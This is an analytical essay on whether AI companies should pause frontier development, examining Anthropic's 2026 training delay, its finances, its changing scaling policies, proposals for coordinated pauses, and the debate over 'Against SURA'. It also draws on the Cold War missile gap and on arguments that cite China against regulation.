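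However, Anthropic has a great deal of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That would cover computing at this year's rate for about 22 months if the company earned nothing, leaving aside wages and other costs. It also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the stock market listing on 19 November raised another $81 billion, although any existing shareholders who sold shares kept the money from those sales.

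Some people doubt that a safety-minded organisation needs to spend this much. Campbell, a witness in the Musk trial, said that commercial products need massive computing power but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve" OpenAI's original non-profit mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. An organisation can advise governments on a small budget, but to study the dangers of the newest models it must either build them or persuade their developers to give it access.

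### How investors and customers responded

Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 11 days after its stock market listing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

This counts against the view that investors would flee, but it isn't good evidence that they liked the delay. There were rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have attracted buyers. A move of this size was also not unusual, since the shares had fallen more than 6% before the market opened on 20 November, during a wider fall in AI stocks (Randall (2026), in *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*).

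Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gave investors before the listing, had already disclosed that the company put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the prospectus warned that safety measures might slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. Investors still bought the shares, and the company raised a record sum despite disclosing a short delay. This doesn't show that it could raise as much while planning to stop for a year.

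Investors may even prefer some caution. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reports that, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, the public backlash against AI made potential buyers doubt that the listing could go ahead on time. A slowdown that calms politicians could protect the value of investors' shares.

Investors reacted worse to the prospect of an industry-wide slowdown. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in September after Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for one, and sees the reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down. But Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, so the stocks that fell were those of other companies, some of which would sell fewer chips if every developer slowed down. Altman also said that month that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.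 Karpf complained that Amodei, by contrast, "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Customers will feel the November delay only when the next model reaches them later than planned. The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how they behave when a developer falls behind. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in that period, yet its revenue rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, which he considered disappointing by the company's standards. Anthropic seems to have lost some growth by falling behind for a few months, but kept its existing business. It was still releasing new models, though, and customers might have been less patient if it had stopped.

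### What the law allows

The law is not much of an obstacle to slowing down for Anthropic, at least, though executives sometimes suggest that they owe it to shareholders to keep going. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

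Under the Delaware statute, directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. A board with evidence of serious danger could therefore lawfully pause for months and accept lower profits. Directors of an ordinary company could probably defend a short pause too, because a stolen model or a disaster would also cost shareholders a lot.

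The difference matters more when a lot of money is at stake. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public interest as well.

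The law allows a pause but rarely requires one. Only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so members of the public who think Anthropic is endangering them cannot.

Outside shareholders would also struggle to force Anthropic to restart. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees therefore have some formal power, as well as the threat of leaving, which OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Employees paid partly in shares will also notice how a pause affects the share price.

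### Short pauses, long pauses and reassigned staff

A developer that reassigns its capability researchers, as Anthropic has begun to do, is less likely to lose them and their knowledge to rivals, because they keep their salaries and shares. Nolan reported that the first few dozen researchers Anthropic moved to safety work will stay there indefinitely. Some may still leave if they mainly want to train new models, and they have more reason to leave if the move is indefinite than if it lasts three months. Moving researchers to product work instead would help the company keep customers, but the extra revenue could later pay for faster capability research.

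Few people are likely to change jobs over six weeks. At this year's rate, Anthropic's computing obligations for that period come to about $8 billion. It would waste much less than that, because it can use the capacity to serve customers and run smaller research projects.

A pause of several years would be harder to fund. Anthropic expects obligations of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be only about $67 billion a year, and it would probably fall as rivals released better models. A company with contracts like these could not by itself pay for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary unless it renegotiated the contracts or resold the capacity. The most likely buyers would be other AI developers.

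Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The more computing power it commits to buy, the more expensive that promise will be to keep. Shorter contracts and a larger cash reserve would make the promise more credible.

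## Conditional pauses: company policies and proposals

A developer that fears losing staff, customers and its lead can promise to pause if its rivals do. Since 2023, frontier developers have made their safety policies depend on rivals' behaviour, and researchers have proposed agreements that would bind several companies or countries. The wording matters because a company can keep some of these promises without ever pausing.

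### How Anthropic's promise changed

In September 2023 Anthropic released its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. The policy always had an exception for competitors, which according to Williams and Freund originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a malicious developer on course to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own protections, and it would then urge the US government to regulate. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

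Until February 2026, Anthropic promised strong protections but could relax them if rivals' protections were weaker. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it promises more modest protections and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. An appendix on competitors covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
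| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Companies usually make the "someone else will build it" argument when rivals are close behind and careless. None of these situations matches that case, and Anthropic promises no delay in it. The promise in the second row also no longer applies if even one careless competitor has a comparable model. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

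In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished them. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Williams and Freund report that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause.

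They thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. But they pointed out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. If a company reports that the risk is unacceptable but releases the model anyway, the report will not have the same effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same three situations. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. It also changed its definition of a highly capable model between February and July. In February the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July the definition required either that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress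 had doubled its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. The threshold would not be met if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research without triggering any of its promises about competitors.

Anthropic reported reaching this threshold in the autumn, shortly before it delayed its next model. Its policy probably did not require that delay. Google was already crediting faster Gemini releases partly to recursive self-improvement, so Anthropic is unlikely to have had clear evidence that no competitor was close. Not every competitor had shown that it could contain the risk, either. Anthropic seems to have done more than it had promised, which is to its credit but leaves outsiders unable to predict when it will do so again.

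The new policy addresses the argument about rivals directly. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish the comparison, subject to redactions. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must both approve the report.

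### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved the right to do

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, conclude that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would still keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

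In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did the same. It did not name the organisations or say how many would have to adopt them.

Exceptions like these could lead developers to weaken their safeguards one after another. Suppose a developer with weak safeguards releases a dangerous model. OpenAI could respond by lowering its safeguards to just above that developer's level, and Google could then cite both companies as a reason to weaken its own. OpenAI's condition requires it to stay more protective than the careless developer, so how far it can lower its safeguards depends on how weak that developer's are.

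In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This is the only one of these promises under which a company would leave the race because a rival was winning. It would also reduce the number of separate systems that could fail. In the earlier example with made-up risks of 10% and 15%, a developer that joined its more dangerous rival would cut the total risk from 23.5% to 15%, or lower if it improved the rival's safety.

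But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close that rival is to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. A company that believes it is the most responsible developer will seldom decide that another one qualifies. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google in December 2026.

### Why mutual promises can leave everyone free to continue

If each company promises to stop once the others have verifiably stopped, their promises can preserve a joint pause but can't start one. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make this promise while none of them has stopped. None has to stop first, so all three can carry on at full speed for years without breaking their word. If all three had already stopped, the same promise would keep them stopped.

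In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. If OpenAI made a matching statement, the two statements would sound like progress without requiring either company to change anything.

Companies can avoid the deadlock by changing the condition. They could agree to stop on a fixed date once every company on a list has signed the same text. No company has to stop first, so signing gives up no lead. But requiring every signature gives each company a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot come into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them never have. A rule that starts the pause when, say, four of five companies have signed would remove the veto but leave one competitor free to continue.

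Companies could tie a pause to an event, such as a model failing a safety test. Alternatively, one company could stop first for a limited time and see whether others follow.

### What an agreement has to settle

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. All of them would study the danger, take precautions, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. One relies on public pressure, another on an agreement between companies, a third on a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and the fourth on a legal requirement. They thought competition law was one of the main obstacles.

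This scheme reduces the problem with Anthropic's old policy, because a company that reports a failed test no longer has to stop alone. But a company could still avoid bad results by testing leniently, and a company that had fallen behind might gain by reporting a danger, since the leaders would then have to stop. A single auditor would help with both problems.

The trigger for a pause also needs to be clear. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger began. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that real thresholds for danger are just as unclear. Developers could instead agree on an arbitrary limit, such as an amount of computing power. This would be easier to check than how dangerous a model is, but it would stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

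*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes that approach. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Countries would register clusters of more than about 16 advanced chips and let inspectors check how they were used. They would also outlaw research that could make superintelligence possible with less computing power. Existing AI services could continue. The researchers thought the treaty would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if countries had adopted it at once, but that better training methods could weaken it. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

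How hard a pause is to verify depends on what stops:

- Releases. Customers would notice a new model at once, but not one that the company used only internally.
- Large training runs. These occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inspectors could monitor data centres and their power use, but would need to tell training apart from serving customers.
- Capability research. A small experiment looks much like ordinary computing work. Only someone with access to staff, code and records could tell whether it had stopped.

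Embedded evaluators could do some of this checking. METR already works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other had stopped, without passing on technical details. It would need wider access at OpenAI, and similar access at Google, Meta and xAI. Nobody has comparable access to Moonshot or Zhipu.

The parties also have to agree on how long the pause lasts and what happens if someone cheats. Suppose evaluators report once a month and the other companies need two weeks to respond. A rival that started cheating on the first day would gain about six weeks before the others resumed. A company with a year's lead could tolerate that loss, but it would be serious for one with a two-month lead, so close competitors need more frequent checks.

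If one company breaks a pause, the others can punish it only by resuming their own work, which brings back the danger they were trying to avoid. Governments could fine it or cut off its supply of chips. A pause with a fixed end date is easier to accept than an open-ended one, but developers may rush to be first once it ends, much as the nuclear powers rushed to finish tests before their moratorium began in 1958.

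### Employees and governments

The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" gathered 1,386 signatures from AI company employees. It was a request to government and did not commit the signatories to any action. It is still relevant to whether a joint pause would work, because the signatories came from several leading companies, and a developer has less reason to fear losing researchers during a pause if its rivals stop too. But the signatories chose to sign, so their views may not be typical of those companies' much larger workforces.

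In early December, Amodei's position was that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. This is a conditional pause for a whole country. Because he thought China was very unlikely to join, it is close in practice to a decision not to pause. It is still milder than his view a week earlier, when he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was both undesirable and infeasible.

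Some of the restrictions he supports do not depend on China. In the same November essay, he asked Congress for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 60-to-90-day waits he proposed would delay development by two to five months, so he appears willing to give up a good part of the American lead over China without any promise from Beijing. He makes only a longer or more complete stop conditional on China.

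Williams and Freund argued in the spring that if Anthropic faced a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of research by January 15, 2027.

Supporters of a joint pause complain that people mistake it for a unilateral one. In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that America and China both stop training new models, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter would welcome the objection that China might refuse, or might agree and cheat in secret. Verification has to address that objection. The supporter also points out that both countries could keep running their existing models,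 so the pause would require much less sacrifice than opponents assume.

### "Against SURA"

Alexander opposes telling careful companies to stop regardless of what others do. In *Against SURA*, the essay that started the debate of November 2026, he coined the term "SURA" for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander says supporters of SURA believe that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue, that safety-minded employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep racing. He adds that they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

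Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Under his fallback, Plan C, the most safety-minded companies keep as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together, put their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. He thinks a large share of the good outcomes would come this way, and that SURA sacrifices them for a slightly better chance of Plan A. He doubts that SURA even improves that chance.

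Some invented figures show what this argument depends on. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and would then prevent disaster 90% of the time, while Plan C would prevent it 50% of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is

(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.50) = 54%.

If unilateral stopping doubled the chance of Plan A to 20%, it would be worthwhile only if Plan C's success rate stayed above 45%. But if Plan C had only a 20% chance of success at the start, unilateral stopping would be worthwhile even if it cut that chance to 12%. People who expect Plan C to fail have little to lose by undermining it. Much of the disagreement about SURA is therefore about how hard it is to make AI safe quickly.

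Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, sided with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he argued that companies reduce the risk through costly measures, such as closer monitoring during training or delays when something looks dangerous, and can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. In his view, if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* supports the idea that close races are dangerous, although in its model removing a competitor can also make the race safer.

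Decker also saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, a pause now would spend the lead too early. But leading companies often change places within months, so a lead gained by racing today may not exist in three years either. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he wrote that his views were independent of it.)

### The objections to Plan C

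Mowshowitz accepted Alexander's main point, that a large share of good outcomes may come without a global pause, but disputed the assumption that the plans compete. He thought extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C, but tentatively expected reasonable ones to help it on balance. People who resign from AI companies and warn the public may make both plans more likely to work. He also thought anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, whereas Alexander put the burden of proof on the people who want to stop.

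Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the plan could not be a rule for everyone. He thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, but a rival that thinks itself the careful one can follow Plan C just as confidently. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) compares the plan with openly nationalist calls for America to win the race. The tone is very different, but in both cases people who believe they are the good side speed up to be ready before the bad side arrives. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in his views and thought anyone with more was crazy.

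Glover would have wanted a fairer version of this test, such as "what if every company that really was more careful did that?" Alexander could accept the results of that rule. Buterin's objection would still apply, but as a concern about error, because no company can be trusted to judge whether it is the careful one, and if several misjudge this, they will all accelerate.

Alexander replied that he had repeatedly said he favoured bargaining (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves, though he accepted that they might fail to do so. According to Pace, who strongly dislikes his position, Alexander then offered analogies to supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction.

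The risk Alexander conceded is large. The pause in Plan C can last only as long as the participants' lead over the best company that stays out. If all the leading American companies took part, that lead might be about seven months, the average Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index. If Google stayed out, it would be a few months at most. The companies would also have to reach their agreement when AGI was close, which is when the threat of future punishment is weakest in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. And they would have to recognise the critical moment, although Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed much simpler thresholds.

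Plan C's advantage is that researchers could study the most dangerous models directly, whereas a pause today would leave them with weaker ones. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead is a one-company version of the same idea, and it has the same weakness, because a developer a few months ahead may never be sure its lead is significant.

### Promise first or pause first

Geoffrey Irving answered Alexander by defending a different kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capability research too. It moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if the pause does not lead others to pause. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits everyone. It can adjust the terms later to fit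 what other companies and governments do. Irving said Alexander had attacked a weaker proposal and admitted as much deep in his essay.

They also disagree about which commitment is easier to obtain. Companies seem more likely to agree to pause if others do than to pause regardless, since a conditional promise requires less of them. Irving denied that this makes conditional pauses strictly easier. A conditional promise is harder to carry out than an order to stop a training run on Monday, because the company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

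Events in 2026 partly support Irving. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on their own terms, while no company has paused under a promise that depended on its rivals. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI's followed incidents that would have forced some response anyway. They show that a company can stop for a few weeks, but not that one would stop for several months to set an example.

Irving's plan can also run into ambiguous evidence, because when the trial period ends, the company still has to judge whether any rival has followed. A rival might have slowed down quietly, or might only claim to have. If the evidence is unclear, a company that promised to pause only if its rivals did will carry on, whereas one that stopped first will at least have paused for the trial period.

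The payoffs from the stag hunt give an idea of the cost of going first. Two developers got 6 each if both paused and −1.25 each if both continued, and a developer that paused alone got −2.4. A developer that had to commit itself for the whole period needed to be more than 37% sure that its rival would pause. Suppose instead that it pauses for a tenth of the period and then resumes if the rival has not followed. If nobody follows, it gets

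(0.1 × −2.4) + (0.9 × −1.25) = −1.365,

which is only 0.115 worse than if it had never paused. If the rival joins after the trial, it gets 5.16. The trial is therefore worth making if the chance of being followed is above about 2%. For a trial lasting half the period, the figure is 16%.

This assumes that gains and losses build up evenly over time. A developer that paused just as a rival was about to gain a permanent lead could lose far more. The trial would also achieve nothing if the rival were in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would prefer to continue whether or not the developer paused.

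A conditional promise gives up even less, so pausing first is the better choice only if it makes a joint pause more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival would sign a workable agreement if nobody paused first. With the same payoffs, a trial lasting a tenth of the period is better only if it raises the chance of a joint pause to about 13%. The dispute between Irving and Alexander therefore depends on whether a visible sacrifice would persuade a rival that a promise alone would not. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 probably helped bring about a joint moratorium, although the moratorium began only seven months later, after much public pressure.

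A company can also do both, by pausing for a fixed period and announcing in advance what its rivals would have to do for it to stay paused. Anthropic has announced a six-week delay but has not told rivals what they could do to extend it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's condition for extending the delay, which is that Anthropic is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

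## Telling sound uses from self-serving ones

Anthropic will judge its own progress in January, and waiting longer would cost it money. Most people who argue that someone else will build AI anyway have a similar stake in being believed. That is a reason to check their claims, but a claim that a rival is two months behind can be true even if the person making it profits from it.

Sincerity doesn't make the argument sound either. A chief executive may be very worried about AI and still misjudge how close competitors are. Showing that a speaker believes the argument therefore takes different evidence from showing that its premises are true.

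### How motives shape beliefs

In a 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that seem fair to them. The replacement claim easily provides such a reason, because nobody can observe what a rival would do during a pause that hasn't happened. In the experiments with mice and donations, people used the excuse even for €10.

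The bias seems to enter while people read the evidence. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of students bargain over the same lawsuit, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. When the students learned their roles before reading the case file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterward. AI executives always know which side they are on, but before seeing a test result, they can at least write down what result would make them stop.

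### Six tests

| Question | What would count as passing | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| How close are rivals? | A dated estimate for the dangerous capability and the likeliest replacement, with a method outsiders can check | "Others are right behind us" |
| What would make the speaker stop? | A measurable finding, published in advance, with someone else as judge | A promise to stop if the work ever seems unsafe |
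| Does the speaker support binding rules? | Backing a particular bill that would cost the speaker something | Backing regulation in general, or rules the speaker already meets |
| Does the speaker accept costs when others offer to coordinate? | Signing a workable agreement and giving up revenue or part of a lead | Adding a new condition each time rivals agree |
| How does the speaker use a lead? | Delays while ahead, and published figures for staff and computing power moved to safety | Safety work that mainly improves products |
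| Could a rival use the same argument? | Accepting it from the rival, or naming a difference that outsiders can verify | "We are the responsible ones" |

Only the evidence about rivals bears directly on whether the replacement claim is true. The other questions are about how speakers behave when the argument becomes inconvenient, which helps outsiders decide how far to trust claims they can't check. A developer could behave badly on every one of these questions and still be right about its rival.

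### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a declassified set of internal papers, records that US intelligence agencies forecast in December 1957 that the Soviets could have 500 by mid-1961 at the latest. The *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list what each agency had predicted in 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had much better evidence and cut their joint estimate to between 10 and 25, as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) shows. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four.

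| Estimate | Soviet missiles or launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Joint forecast, December 1957 | 500 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later historical count | 4 |

The Air Force ran the American long-range missile programme, so it had the most to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles, and its estimates were the highest. It was still dissenting after the new evidence came in. But motive can't explain the whole error. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and even their estimates were more than ten times too high. According to the CIA papers, the problem was a lack of evidence. Analysts could not see most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles, and they decided that finding none did not mean there were none. They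 would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed them. Khrushchev's boasting also added to the error.

John F. Kennedy gained the most politically. In his 1960 presidential campaign he warned of "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival", a line that Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, calls his most powerful. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that he "consistently mischaracterized" the trend, and Day rejects the common story that officials withheld the facts from him until he took office. A former official recalled in a WGBH interview that within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration, his Pentagon had concluded that the gap was "in our favor". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later told him that the myth's creators were "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon"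 (JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*), so if he was right, most of them were sincere.

The United States kept building missiles after it learned that there was no missile gap. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because many members of Congress still believed in the gap. A writer in The New York Review of Books argued that he had given in to Kennedy, speeding up the arms race and wasting billions of dollars. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) conceded that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed such a large arsenal, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. He did have reason to expect some Soviet growth, since the September 1961 estimate still predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers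 by mid-1963.

Voters couldn't check the warnings of a missile gap because the estimates were secret, even though the dates and numbers cited looked like good evidence about a rival. People also kept arguing for more missiles after the finding that should have ended the argument. And a Soviet planner looking at 1,000 Minutemen could have made the same argument with much better evidence.

### Continuing in order to keep influence

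Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that says it must stay at the frontier to make the industry safer. Its best defence is Amodei's argument about influence, backed by visible sacrifices. Constantin reports that, besides delaying its next model and moving staff, the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its researchers also published a dated comparison with a Chinese rival's cyber skills. Anthropic does better than most developers both in its evidence about rivals and in how it uses its lead.

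Anthropic's record on binding rules is worse. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that the company had been circulating to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House proposal. Hashim thought the bill might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. This was awkward for Anthropic, which had long justified leading the field partly by the influence it would gain in Washington.

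Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill made some safety advocates "viscerally angry", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He added that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, people reasonably take it as what the company is asking for.

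In early December, Amodei accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that the clause letting federal law override state law was too broad. He said the company would back the measures he had proposed in November, with federal rules mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he also defended the company's earlier lobbying in California as an attempt to get the strictest rules politically possible. Both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had attacked the company for that lobbying.

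Outsiders will soon be able to check Amodei's promise against what Anthropic does about particular bills. The company risks little by praising strict rules if Congress is unlikely to pass them, and Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. It would be more revealing if the company backed a strict bill that had the votes to pass.

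Anthropic has not clearly said what finding would make it stop. It dropped its old promise to pause. Amodei has said the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he named no measurement or outside judge. Nobody has yet offered Anthropic a workable joint pause, so whether it would accept one is untested.

OpenAI could also claim to be staying at the frontier so that someone responsible has influence there. To reject that claim while making the same one, Anthropic needs a difference that others can verify. It has some evidence of such a difference from Zhipu, whose safeguards failed tests that Anthropic's passed, although Anthropic ran those tests itself. It has less evidence of a difference from OpenAI, because the two companies tested each other in 2025 and found weaknesses in both companies' models.

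### Citing China against regulation

American politicians and lobbyists often cite China when they oppose rules for American companies. Arbel and Tokson collected examples from 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to out-innovate China, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea, saying the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way (TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*).

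Many of these speakers have something to gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit through their investments or from looser regulation. But it also quotes an account of private conversations in which senior Biden administration officials kept returning to China and described every move as an effort to stay ahead of it. Those officials were probably sincere, since they had no audience to persuade.

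Lobbying records reveal little about motives. American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills and agencies they lobby on, but not which side they take or what they say about China. Testimony is more informative. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to hostility between countries. One witness, IBM's Christina Montgomery, asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Such rules would leave companies free to train any model they liked.

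The argument has a serious defence. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that American permits and regulations make it hard to supply enough energy for large data centres, while some undemocratic countries have both the energy and the freedom to build quickly. Anthropic itself argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power that they should not waste. If a small delay could give a dictatorship a decisive military advantage, even a useful safety rule might not be worth the delay.

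The defence is stronger against some rules than others. Slow permits for power plants directly limit computing power, while a requirement to report dangerous test results does not. A rule that delayed each American release by a month while research continued would preserve most of the seven-month average lead over China. Opponents of a rule should say how many months they think it would shorten the lead by, but they seldom do. The complaint that 50 different state laws would slow companies down is also reasonable, but it supports having one federal law rather than none.

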